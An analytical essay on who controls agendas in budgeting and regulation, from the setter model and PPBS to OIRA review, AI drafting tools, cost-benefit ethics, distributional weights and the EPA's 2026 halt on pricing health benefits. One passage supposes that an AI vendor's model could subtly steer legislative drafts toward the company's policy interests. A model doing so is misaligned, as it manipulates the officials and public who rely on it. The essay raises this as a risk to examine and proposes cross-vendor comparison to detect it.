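In many American school districts, a board proposes a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the law fixed in advance, called the status quo. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out what happens when only one body, the agenda setter, can make proposals.

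Suppose a legislature is voting on a program's budget, and the status quo is $20 million. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues wanting more as wanting less, wants $50 million. The official who makes the proposal wants $90 million. Each legislator votes for the status quo or the proposal, whichever is closer to the amount they want.

If anyone could propose an amount, competition would lead to 50, because a majority prefers 50 to any alternative. But only the official can propose one. An offer of 90 would fail because it is 40 away from the median legislator's ideal, while the status quo is only 30 away. An offer of 80 would leave the median legislator indifferent. The official therefore offers just under 80, say 79, and wins with the votes of the median legislator and everyone who wants more than 50. Most legislators would have preferred 50, but they could vote only on the official's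 offer.

The result depends heavily on what happens if the proposal fails.

| Status quo | Its distance from the median legislator's ideal | Best result the official can get |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 90 |
| 20 | 30 | just under 80 |
| 40 | 10 | just under 60 |
| 60 | 10 | 60 (no increase can pass) |

As long as the status quo is below 50, lowering it helps the official, because the median legislator then has more to lose by voting no. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a "zero-base" budgeting bill then before Congress. The bill would have made Congress reauthorise programs at least every five years, starting from zero, to weed out the outdated ones. They thought it might instead strengthen the agencies that ran popular programs, because members who could not let a program lapse would approve more money than they wanted to.

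They also compared the model with cost-benefit analysis, using the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If the new bridge is worth building, its recommended scale under standard analysis is the same whether the old bridge is sound or falling down. But a department that controls the proposal can get more money if the old bridge is worse. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore expose agenda power if someone outside the department does it.

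The model, as Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model*, "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It has one vote, no amendments and no bargaining between members, and it assumes the setter knows what everyone wants. Relaxing these assumptions does not always weaken the setter, though. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make a series of proposals, each adapted to the result of the previous vote. The setter ends up with exactly the policy it wants, whatever the initial status quo, even when voters think ahead. This requires a policy with enough dimensions, such as the division of money among many districts, so that the setter can always find a majority willing to move from the current policy. It would not work on the single scale above, where no majority would leave 50 for a higher amount.

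Legislatures usually allow some amendments, but leaders can often prevent them. US House leaders can bring a bill to the floor under a closed rule, which bars amendments. In 1995, members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to the prime minister's budget. The prime minister made the budget a matter of confidence, so rejecting it would have brought down the government. The house passed it without the amendments.

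Control over analysis is a second way to limit which proposals can pass, and it can work even when the rules allow amendments. Suppose any legislator may propose 50, but the budget office has published estimates only for 20 and 79. A member who proposes 50 must ask colleagues to vote for something whose effects nobody has estimated, and many will refuse. Analysts can also use this control against the official. If every proposal needs an estimate and the analysts study only 60 and 95, the official has to choose 60, because 95 would lose to the status quo. The analysts have moved the result from 79 to 60 without proposing anything.

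### From the services to the Secretary of Defense

Before 1961, the Army, Navy and Air Force set the agenda by drawing up their own budgets. The Navy's Polaris missile submarines competed for money with its other ships, and an admiral could decide between them.

The program structure made weapons from different services compete with each other. It grouped the Navy's Polaris submarines with the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles in one category, strategic retaliatory forces. Because these weapons were now competing to deter a Soviet attack, only somebody above both services could choose between them, so McNamara did not have to argue that he should make the choice.

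McNamara also needed options that the services had not written. The Systems Analysis office, headed by the economist Alain Enthoven, prepared draft memoranda for the president on the main groups of forces. Each draft compared alternatives and recommended one. The services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then commented, and McNamara decided. In their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith argued that a Secretary without independent analysts could do little more than referee among the services' proposals. They also stressed that the office only advised and could not give the services orders.

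This defence is right about formal authority, but the office's drafts still determined what everyone else argued about. A general who disliked a draft had to dispute its assumptions and its measure of effectiveness, usually with less practice than the office's analysts. After a few years the services had learned to argue this way, which helped them win particular arguments but meant accepting that the arguments would be quantitative.

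Some of the sharpest doubts came from people close to the reform. Roland McKean had co-written the book behind McNamara's changes with Charles Hitch. *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), an article on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, reports that McKean came to fear PPBS could lend itself to centralised control and the suppression of alternatives, even though its main selling point was comparing them. The economist James Schlesinger, who later became Secretary of Defense, worked with McKean on the problem in 1963 and 1964. Schlesinger proposed that central control seemed essential for expensive decisions about forces that depended on one another. He thought the case for decentralisation was powerful for cheap, independent research projects, since a failure would do little harm to the overall plan.

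The effect of analysis is hard to separate from the effect of McNamara, a forceful Secretary whose legal powers Congress had strengthened in 1958. Hammond, in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration*, called the change a major management revolution, but noted that few if any of the techniques were new. A later change under Melvin Laird, Secretary from 1969, helps to separate the two. The department kept PPBS, but each service now wrote its own program memorandum first, and the Secretary then reviewed it and issued a decision. A history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara’s top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020) treats this as a significant difference, because the services no longer had to respond to a proposal from the Secretary's office.

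The categories, the five-year plan and much of the analysis survived, but the services went back to writing the first proposal. Quantified analysis strengthened whoever used it to write that proposal, which is fairly good evidence that it does not centralise power by itself.

### Civilian agencies and the Budget Bureau

Johnson's order that each civilian agency create a planning staff under its head was meant to have a similar effect. *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* (Radin, 1997) lists giving top officials control over fragmented bureaus as one of three goals of these early analysis offices. Those officials would also set the agenda for the analysis. A bureau chief could therefore find that someone else had chosen the questions about the bureau's program and the alternatives to it.

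The Budget Bureau gained as well. It supervised the system, but it also raised many of the topics for special studies and could use the results when it reviewed agencies' budgets. If the Bureau asked an agency to compare its job-training program with three cheaper ones, an agency that did so honestly might write the best available case for cutting its own program. The Bureau could object to the analysis if it was done badly. An overseer that also uses the studies has more reason to request comparisons that help it hold down spending than a study of what a larger program would achieve.

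Johnson's complaints about the civilian agencies suggest that analysis shifted less power there than in Defense. A bureau chief with friends on the appropriations committee could ignore a memorandum that an admiral had to heed. Analysis added much more to the power of officials who could already enforce their decisions than to the power of those who could not.

The advantage also faded as more offices hired analysts. By the mid-1970s, Radin writes, analysis offices had spread from the top of federal departments down to individual programs. The central planning office of what is now the Department of Health and Human Services, opened in 1965, lost its monopoly on policy advice as other units hired their own analysts, who argued with the central ones. Radin tells of a new deputy assistant secretary whose staff said their job was to advise the Secretary, although none of them had ever dealt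 directly with the Secretary.

### OIRA's power to delay and change rules

OIRA's power works differently, because it reviews proposals that agencies write. Suppose the earlier numbers now measure how strict a rule is, where 20 means no rule, OIRA wants 50 and the agency wants 90. If OIRA could only approve or reject, the agency would send a draft at 79 and OIRA would clear it. But OIRA can also hold the draft while it asks for changes. If the agency expects to wait indefinitely unless it accepts 50, it will probably accept, since it prefers 50 to no rule. The power to suggest changes, backed by the threat of delay, makes the reviewer something close to a setter.

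The office has used this power selectively. It reviewed 2,000 to 3,000 rules a year under Reagan's order, according to the Congressional Research Service, and 500 to 700 a year after Clinton limited review to significant rules. OIRA has rarely returned a draft. John Graham, who became its head in July 2001, oversaw about 20 returns in the following eight months, more than in Clinton's eight years in office. The pace then slowed, and OIRA officials said this was because agencies had learned what the office expected. If they were right, few returns in a year could mean that the office was especially influential, because agencies had already written what it wanted.

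Changes to drafts are a better measure, but still a rough one. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on 85 drafts that health, safety and environmental agencies had changed or withdrawn during review, or that OIRA had returned. The auditors judged that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of those 25, and for 7 of those 11, at least some of OIRA's recommendations resembled what the outside parties wanted. The auditors could not tell whether the contacts had influenced OIRA's recommendations.

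The figure of 25 out of 85 overstates OIRA's effect on the average rule, because the sample left out drafts that OIRA cleared without changes. But agencies often discuss a rule informally with OIRA before submitting it, and changes made then are much harder to trace.

Graham also sent agencies "prompt letters" that suggested new rules. One urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats. An agency could decline, so a prompt letter was weaker than a return, but it gave the office a way to put a subject on an agency's agenda.

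A slow review keeps existing law in force longer, so it helps the polluter when an agency proposes a new limit on pollution and the people downwind when the agency proposes to repeal it. An administration that wants to repeal rules quickly therefore has little use for a strong reviewer, even one in the White House. By setting short review periods for repeals in 2025, OMB reduced OIRA's leverage over deregulation in particular.

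### Wildavsky's objection

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought these shifts of power were built into the method. He had written in 1961 that the crucial question in budgeting was "whose preferences are to prevail", a passage that Jones and McCaffery (1994) quote at the start of *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting*. In "The Political Economy of Efficiency" (1966), he applied that question to cost-benefit analysis, systems analysis and program budgeting.

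Wildavsky's argument begins with a harmless case he called pure efficiency, in which somebody sets an objective and a technician finds the cheapest way to meet it. But whether an objective is worth pursuing often depends on what it costs, so the analyst adjusts it to the available resources. An analyst who does this "has graduated from being a mere technician" and creates a new objective, as Wildavsky (1967) wrote in *PPBS*, a later version of the essay.

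Suppose a minister asks for the cheapest way to prevent 8 factory deaths a year. The analyst finds that preventing 6 would cost half as much and recommends that plan. This may be excellent advice, but the analyst has changed the minister's objective. If the memorandum describes only the cheaper plan, the minister may not notice.

Wildavsky thought program budgeting went further, because somebody had to define the government's purposes and group its activities under them. This favoured the president over Congress, large departments over their bureaus, and Washington over the states. He concluded that the system contained a theory of who should govern, although its supporters presented it as a way to economise. He also blamed political scientists for failing to make the case for bargaining. *History of Thought in Defense Acquisitions* (Lofgren, 2017) quotes his suggestion that efficiency may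 have become the one true religion because "its prophets could so easily conquer".

Defenders of PPBS replied that analysts informed elected leaders but did not bind them. Schultze, the former budget director, argued in lectures published in 1968 that analysts should take part in political bargaining as advocates for efficiency, alongside advocates for farmers or the Navy. Leaders could also overrule the analysts. McNamara and his analysts opposed a large missile defence system, partly because the Soviet Union could offset it cheaply. Johnson nevertheless approved a limited system in 1967 under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs.

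The missile decision shows that a president could reject an analysis, but it doesn't fully answer Wildavsky. The median legislator in the setter model can also say no and knows exactly what both options are, yet still ends up with 79 instead of 50. Johnson was in a better position because the Joint Chiefs and their allies in Congress gave him another option backed by military expertise. An undersecretary who receives three alternatives from the only analytic staff in the building is formally just as free to reject them, but that freedom is much less useful.

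The strongest claim in Wildavsky's essay, that the method centralises power by its nature, fits McNamara's Pentagon but fits Laird's much less well. The weaker claim has held up better. The categories, objectives and options in an analysis affect who wins, so whoever chooses them exercises power even when the calculations are correct.

### Instruction, target and model

In AI drafting, the instruction largely determines which options are considered, as the program structure did in PPBS. If an official asks a model for three ways to require safety equipment in factories, the model will produce three requirements with different deadlines and penalties. A tax on accidents or a subsidy for safer machines may never appear, because the official asked for a requirement. The minister then sees three drafts and may reasonably think that somebody has considered the full range of options. The official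 can also add two weak drafts with almost no effort to make the favoured one look moderate. An analyst in 1966 could have done the same, but would have had to spend several weeks on the weak options.

Whoever sets the target may have even more power than whoever types the instruction. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, required all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, in an effort to cut regulation by one-third. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the software scans regulations and guidance documents for ways to streamline them. Vulcan also advertises that it can draft statutes and regulations with supporting citations.

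This resembles the change in Defense in 1961. An agency that would once have decided which of its rules to reopen now has to deal with candidates from a tool that the governor chose. The reduction target also narrows what the tool looks for. Enthoven's analysts could, in principle, tell McNamara to buy more of something, but software set to find reductions will not report that a rule on nursing homes is too weak unless somebody asks it to. Still, the mandate is better evidence of what the governor wanted than of what the software changed, because Virginia's agencies had been cutting regulations towards an earlier target since 2022.

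Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, disputes part of McQue's account. McQue writes that, according to Vulcan, the US Department of Education and a South Carolina political committee called DOGESC also use the company's tools. In a comment below the article, Jones called the description very inaccurate and denied working with either. He also said nobody had contacted the company, whereas McQue writes that Vulcan did not respond to requests for comment. In that comment, Jones did not specifically challenge the passage about Virginia.

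The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that President Trump created in January 2025, proposed a larger target. In July 2025, The Washington Post reported on an internal presentation about a DOGE tool for reviewing some 200,000 federal regulations. The plan was to eliminate about half of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, on the ground that no statute required them. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the tool had already helped make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks. A White House spokesman told the newspaper that nobody had approved a single plan. The presentation is therefore evidence of DOGE's ambition, but it doesn't show how many rules the government repealed.

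DOGE asked whether a statute requires a rule, while OIRA has traditionally asked whether a rule's benefits justify its costs. Many useful rules exist because Congress allowed an agency to act without ordering it to. By choosing the question, DOGE put all of these rules on the list for repeal before anyone had estimated what they were worth.

The housing department's staff also had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool, according to the account of SweetREX in Notice & Comment. In the setter model, this changed the status quo inside the office. The tool's recommendation to repeal a rule now stood unless somebody made a case against it, whereas previously the rule stayed in place unless somebody made a case for repeal. An employee with hundreds of sections to review could not object very often. Each rule legally remained in force until the agency completed a repeal, so the status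 quo had not changed for the courts and the public.

The model's vendor has less visible influence. RAND helped spread a budgeting method, but officials could read its book and argue with it. A vendor chooses the model's training, its hidden standing instructions and sometimes the collection of laws it searches, and officials may not be able to inspect any of them. AI companies also have a stake in laws about AI. Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House of Representatives who regularly uses language models, told McQue that a company could subtly steer drafts towards its own policy interests. But when she asked models about the harms of AI, she was surprised that they gave her evidence that the technology was risky.

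Priestley's experience is evidence against crude censorship, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. A vendor would gain more from a model that defines "high-risk system" narrowly by default than from one that refuses to discuss risk. An office could check for this kind of bias by giving the same instruction to models from several competing companies and comparing the definitions, exemptions and penalties they draft. The comparison would miss any bias the companies share, such as a preference for disclosure rules over liability.

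Whether such defaults matter depends on how much human editors change the draft. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. However, the assistant suggested text as people typed rather than supplying a finished draft, and the participants had no professional duty to get the text right. A closer test would be to give legislative lawyers AI drafts with different penalties or exemptions and count how many of these provisions survived editing. Some probably would, especially in clauses that nobody had given instructions about, but we can't estimate how many from the social media experiment.

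Replacing the human reviewer with another model may not help. The AI agents that Le and colleagues tested often took an action just because it was on the list, so someone who writes the options for such an agent may have even more power than someone who writes them for a minister.

### Could AI strengthen weak legislatures?

*AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) makes a good argument that AI will move power in the opposite direction, by helping legislators take control from the executive. Legislatures delegate many details to agencies partly because they lack the staff to write them. A legislator with a capable model could cover more subjects in more detail, leaving fewer decisions to agencies. Sanders and Schneier think one such tool could help an office about as much as several additional employees, at far lower cost.

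They also see plenty of demand for detailed laws. One study they describe found that significant federal laws enacted under divided government from 1993 to 2014 were 65% more complex than similar laws enacted under unified government. A Congress that distrusts the president has a reason to leave the executive little discretion. In June 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason when it overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

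The benefits could be largest in state legislatures. Sanders and Schneier cite research that found that legislatures with fewer resources borrowed the most bill text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A part-time legislator with no staff often accepts a lobbyist's draft because it is free and complete. Priestley says that legislators in Vermont have neither offices nor paid staff. She used language models to see how other states protect the data they hold, which led her to a California law, a conversation with the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and eventually a bill of her own. This is one case, but the tool helped her find an option that nobody had proposed to her.

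In the setter model, if AI lets any member produce a competent bill at 50, with an estimate of its effects, the official who offers 79 can no longer rely on being the only one who has done the work. Radin's history shows a similar change in policy analysis, which began as an advantage for department heads. Within about a decade, lower offices, congressional committees and interest groups had analysts too. Wildavsky wrote of this in 1979, "It takes one to beat one." The Congressional Budget Office gave Congress its own source of estimates. AI could spread faster than trained economists did, since the councillor in Porto Alegre needed only ChatGPT.

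Procedure is the main limit on how much AI drafting can help ordinary members. A better draft doesn't help a member whose leaders have brought the bill to the floor under a closed rule, or whose committee chair won't schedule a hearing. AI drafting should therefore help ordinary members most in legislatures that have few staff and allow amendments freely. Where leaders control the floor, they will probably get most of the benefit. They could use a model to redraft a proposal after each vote, which would make it much easier to carry out the series of tailored offers that Ali and colleagues studied.

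The legislature's rivals can use the same tools. The Transportation Department wants a draft rule in 20 minutes, and agencies have data about factories and pipelines that legislators lack. Lobbyists can produce more and better amendments. Priestley reports a worry among policy staff that lobbyists will hand AI-written amendments directly to a committee chair and the text will pass without any legislative lawyer reading it, though she knew of no case of this happening. Even a legislator who stops taking drafts from lobbyists may keep some of their language. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that AI models trained on existing laws may make new laws follow past practice, and past practice includes the model bills that legislatures have already copied.

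Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that legislators also have political reasons to stay vague and leave hard decisions to somebody else. AI doesn't change those reasons, so a Congress that wants to avoid blame for a strict emissions limit will still ask the agency to set it, even if a model could easily write the number into the bill.

The argument for legislatures is strongest where the actual shortage is in drafting and research, as in Vermont. As drafts become easier to produce, time for hearings and votes becomes scarcer, and the people who sort the drafts gain power. Software already does some of this sorting. FiscalNote, a company that says it has clients in all three branches of the US federal government, sells PolicyNote, which helps draft legislation and forecasts whether bills will pass. If legislators drop bills with low forecasts, the forecasts help determine the agenda, and nobody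 learns whether the dropped bills could have passed.

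## Which values the numbers left out

A legislator who drops every bill that is unlikely to pass learns nothing about whether those bills were fair. An estimate of net benefit comes closer to answering that question, but it also leaves out some values, for three different reasons.

Analysts can't measure some effects. The hypothetical rule on factory equipment would probably make workers less anxious, but no agency tracks that. Analysts measure other effects without putting a dollar value on them, so a report gives tons of pollution in one table and dollars in another. And some values don't belong in a sum at all. If workers have a right not to face a known hazard without their consent, an employer can't override that right by showing that customers save more than the workers lose.

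Research can help with unmeasured effects, and a measured effect only needs a monetary value. Neither research nor a monetary value helps much with a right, because people who believe in the right object to adding it up with other costs and benefits.

An early PPBS study shows how much the choice of measure matters. In 1966, analysts at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare ranked disease and injury programs by their cost per death prevented. Promoting seat belts ranked very high, at about $87 per death prevented. The ranking was of little use for arthritis, which causes years of pain but few deaths. The analysts also estimated benefits in dollars by adding up avoided medical bills and preserved earnings, so an illness that mainly affected retired people seemed hardly worth curing. Neither measure counted pain, though presumably nobody at the department thought a retired person's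 pain didn't matter.

### Should a life have a price?

Early in 1981, around the time of Reagan's order, Steven Kelman of Harvard argued in "Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique" that an act can be right even if its costs exceed its benefits. One of his examples was an old man in Nazi Germany who considers speaking out against Hitler. The man would lose his pension, and his protest would do nothing to weaken the regime, yet he might still be right to speak. Even if an analyst counted the man's satisfaction at having done his duty as a benefit, that satisfaction couldn't be what made speaking out his duty, because he would feel it only if he already believed it was.

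Kelman also objected to the prices. People value some things partly by refusing to sell them, and an official who prices those things has already changed how the public treats them. People's purchases also don't show what they want from their government, because someone who would pay nothing for a wheelchair ramp may still vote for a law that requires ramps everywhere.

In a 1972 essay, "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?", the legal scholar Laurence Tribe criticised analysts for focusing on end results and neglecting the process that led to them. Suppose one government adopts the factory rule after hearing from the workers, and another imposes the same rule without asking anyone. The net benefit is the same, but many people would think the second government had wronged somebody.

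In a 1974 article, Tribe discussed Los Angeles officials' decision to put plastic trees along a boulevard. If residents come to like plastic trees as much as real ones, cost-benefit analysis gives no reason to object. Tribe worried that such choices help form the preferences people later use to judge them. This matters even more for legislation, since a law on schooling or marriage can change what the next generation wants.

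Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, attacked the pricing of life in their 2004 book *Priceless*. Economists usually infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. This works only if workers know the risks and can find safer work, and many don't or can't. Even a roofer who knowingly accepts a risk for higher pay hasn't agreed to let a factory upwind impose the same risk at the same price. Ackerman and Heinzerling also objected that discounting makes deaths in the distant future count for almost nothing, and that people tend to treat unpriced benefits as zero once they have a total. The prices themselves can be offensive. In one analysis from the early 2000s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. It gave up the practice in 2003 after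 protests.

Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore share much of Ackerman and Heinzerling's enthusiasm for environmental rules, but in *Retaking Rationality* (2008) they defended cost-benefit analysis. They argued that refusing to price a life hides the trade-off but doesn't avoid it. At a 3% discount rate, the invented factory equipment costs about $8.4 million per death prevented. A minister who rejects it because it costs too much has treated preventing a death as worth less than $8.4 million, whether or not anybody wrote the figure down. If the minister then approves another rule at $40 million per death prevented, the government could have saved more people with the same money, and nobody would notice without the figures.

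This is a strong argument against rejecting a rule because of its cost while refusing to discuss prices. It is weaker against Kelman, because the $8.4 million describes the minister's decision only if cost was the reason for it. Ministers also reject rules for being unfair, unlawful or insulting to the people they are meant to protect. So the reply supports using a price to check decisions for consistency more than it supports basing decisions on it.

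Revesz and Livermore also had a tactical reason. If environmentalists refuse to take part in the analysis, they leave industry to supply the numbers. Revesz later ran OIRA during the 2023 revision of Circular A-4.

Leaded gasoline is the most commonly cited example of cost-benefit analysis protecting health. The Reagan administration at first planned to allow more lead, but chose a stricter limit after an analysis showed how large the benefits would be. In a 2005 article with Rachel Massey, however, Ackerman and Heinzerling argued that the first limits on lead, in the 1970s, would probably have failed a cost-benefit test on the evidence then available. Both accounts can be right, because by the 1980s researchers could link the lead in gasoline to the lead in people's blood, while an analyst ten years earlier would have had to leave much of the health benefit unquantified.

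### Did efficiency displace equality?

The philosophical objections concern what the method can represent. In *The Limits of "Thinking like an Economist"*, the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman makes the historical claim that the method changed what American politicians were willing to propose. She describes an "economic style of reasoning" that treats policy problems as questions of incentives, costs and trade-offs, with efficiency as its main value. RAND's analysts brought this style to the Defense Department and then to social policy, while a separate group of economists brought it to market regulation. Between the Kennedy and Carter administrations, new offices, laws and administrative rules made it routine.

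Health insurance is Berman's clearest example. Advocates of a national system had argued that everybody should have medical care because it was a right. An analyst seeking the most efficient program will usually favour means tests and charges for patients, because free care for the well-off costs a lot and changes little. By the 1980s, Berman writes, Democrats who reasoned this way opposed universal health insurance and preferred housing vouchers to public housing. Some Democrats had begun to see arguments based on rights as unserious.

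A review of Berman's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes an episode that supports her argument. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act of 1970 to keep costs out of decisions about health standards. The original ozone limit was 0.08 parts per million. After protests from industry, the EPA's administrator recommended 0.10. A White House review group then looked at the costs, though not the benefits, and favoured 0.16. The agency settled on 0.12. Senator Edmund Muskie, the act's main author, rebuked the officials for considering costs at all. The statute still put health first, but the argument inside the government was now about money. However, the agency had chosen 0.08 in a hurry and with little technical justification, which complicates the example.

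The reviewer rejects Berman's advice that progressives should argue from rights and stop worrying about cost. In the reviewer's view, Berman neglects the fact that someone has to pay for a right to housing, while a right to be left alone mostly requires restraint from others. The review also cites leaded gasoline as a case where the Reagan administration did follow the analysis.

Efficiency displaced universalism, the idea that everybody should have the same entitlement, rather than equality as a whole. Economists often opposed universal programs for giving money to people who didn't need it, and a program limited to the poor can redistribute more per dollar. Milton Friedman and James Tobin, who agreed on little else, both supported a negative income tax, under which the government would pay people with low incomes. Berman acknowledges that American politics was turning conservative for other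 reasons, so her history is better evidence of how officials' arguments changed than of how many programs that change prevented.

### Counting a poorer person's dollar for more

An analyst can put some concern for equality into the sum by using distributional weights, multipliers that count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 recommended this formula:

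wᵢ = (yᵢ / y_median)^(−ε)

Here yᵢ is the affected group's income, y_median is the national median income, and ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. OMB set ε at 1.4. A group with the median income gets a weight of 1, and each doubling of income multiplies the weight by about 0.38.

Suppose the median income is $80,000. A policy takes $100 from someone who earns $40,000 and gives $140 to someone who earns $160,000.

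| | Person earning $40,000 | Person earning $160,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in money | −$100 | +$140 | +$40 |
| Weight | 2.64 | 0.38 | |
| Weighted change | −$264 | +$53 | −$211 |

Applying weights makes the policy fail badly when it would otherwise pass. The richer person would have to gain about $696 for the weighted total to reach zero. Any ε above about 0.24 makes the total negative, so the exact elasticity hardly matters, and the main disagreement is over whether to use weights at all.

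Supporters of distributional weights argue that an unweighted sum isn't neutral, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1 and so gives people with more dollars more influence on the total. With weights, a recorded dollar stands for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

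Opponents say that governments should leave redistribution to taxes. In the example, the government could adopt the policy, tax the richer person $120 and pay it to the poorer one. Both would end up $20 better off than if the government had rejected the policy. This is a good answer if Congress enacts the tax. The agency that writes the rule can't do so, and without the tax, the person on $40,000 has lost $100.

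Weights are also hard to combine with the value of a statistical life. Richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of death, but US agencies generally use one value for everybody. If an analyst instead used each group's own willingness to pay, assumed it rises in proportion to income, and then applied OMB's weights, preventing the death of the person on $40,000 would count for about 1.7 times as much as preventing the death of the person on $160,000.

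*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the revision let agencies decide when to analyse distribution and which groups to consider, but still required them to publish the unweighted totals. The circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to withdraw the circular, and OMB did so in February. The weights were available for those final rules for only a few weeks, so there is almost no record of how agencies would have used them.

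### Transfers that cancel out

The usual reason for ignoring distribution does not apply to rules whose purpose is to distribute money. Congress often leaves the details of a benefit program, including who is eligible, to an agency. As Lienke (2023) points out in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, an agency can hardly leave redistribution to the tax-and-transfer system when it is writing the rules of that system.

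In 2019 the Trump administration proposed tighter eligibility for food stamps. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023) complained in a comment letter that the official analysis counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. The standard method doesn't weight by income, so it correctly adds a transfer up to zero. Under the 2023 weights, if a family on $20,000 loses $100 and taxpayers at the $80,000 median save it, the result is a net loss of $596.

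Tax regulations have the same problem. The government extended cost-benefit analysis to many more of them in April 2018, while the Treasury was implementing a very large tax cut. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Cost-benefit analysis of U.S. tax regulations has failed. What should come next?* (2020) concluded that the analyses revealed little about the merits of the regulations and often missed the giveaways in them. Leiserson and Bryant want tax and transfer rules exempted from the White House requirement, but they still see a use for economic analysis of them. In the passage Speck excerpts, they propose that analysts help officials judge whether what a rule achieves justifies its compliance costs.

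An analyst can estimate how many hours families will spend on a new form and how many of them will give up, but the people who voted for the program should probably decide whether a family on $20,000 ought to get the money.

### The health benefits EPA stopped pricing

Fine particles (often called soot) and ozone are a different case, because analysts had measured and priced their effects for decades. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the benefits of reducing them. It announced the change in the economic analysis for its rule on new gas turbines, where it said earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). The agency will still count emissions, but it won't price their effects again until it is confident enough in its models.

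The EPA's strongest argument concerns a shortcut called benefit per ton. To avoid modelling the atmosphere for every rule, analysts multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average value per ton. But a ton released upwind of a large city harms far more people than a ton released in a desert, and the chemistry varies from place to place. The EPA also doubts the estimated benefits of cleaning air that already meets national standards.

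The analysis shows what remains after the change. These are its figures for 2025 to 2032, discounted at 3%, with the yearly emissions added up.

| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of stricter limits | $19.4 million |
| Net savings from looser limits on efficient turbines | $53 million to $106 million |
| Nitrogen oxides, which help form soot and ozone | between 765 tons less and 220 tons more |
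| Illness and early death | described in words |

On this basis the agency describes the rule as cost saving. A reader can't tell whether it also saves lives, because it's uncertain whether pollution would rise or fall. The agency counts fuel savings over the whole 30-year life of each turbine built by 2032, but stops counting emissions in that year.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) answers the agency point by point. Bryan Hubbell led the team that built the EPA's own software for valuing clean air, so he is defending his work, but he also knows it unusually well. The software reports ranges as well as single figures, and several scientific panels had reviewed and supported the approach. The panels also found that soot is harmful even below the national standard. Costs are uncertain too, since nobody can predict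 what cheaper equipment engineers will invent, yet the turbine analysis covers this uncertainty in only about six lines and still reports the costs.

An uncertain benefit is a reason to publish a wide range, and a blank is the one estimate that nobody believes.

The missing figures could be large. According to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, a 2024 analysis for the same kind of turbines estimated benefits of $27 million to $92 million a year. The final rule differs from the 2024 proposal, so that estimate does not directly apply to it. When the EPA repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, it again did not put a dollar value on the health effects (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026).

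Outside researchers can still estimate benefits that an agency leaves out. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026 with Hubbell among its authors, estimates that repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants will forgo health benefits worth more than double the EPA's projected cost savings. An outside estimate informs the public, but the agency doesn't have to answer it the way it would have to defend its own.

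Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the turbine rule in court in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported. The law gives the challengers only limited help on whether the EPA must put a price on health. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in an interview excerpted by Bracewell (2026) that agencies must consider both costs and benefits, but that courts have not said exactly how. In June the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the EPA abandon its 2024 soot standard (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). That case was about the standard itself and did not settle the pricing question.

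### Budgets that count only costs

Trump's regulatory budgets leave out benefits by design. Executive Order 13771, issued in January 2017, required agencies to repeal two rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump revived the idea in 2025 with Executive Order 14192, which requires ten repeals for each new rule.

Suppose an agency needs $1 billion in savings before it can issue the factory rule. One of its old rules costs $1 billion a year and produces $5 billion in benefits. Several others cost $100 million each and produce almost no benefits. Repealing the valuable rule alone would provide all the savings the agency needs. The public would lose a net $4 billion a year, but the repeal would still count as a success under the budget, which leaves out the lost benefits.

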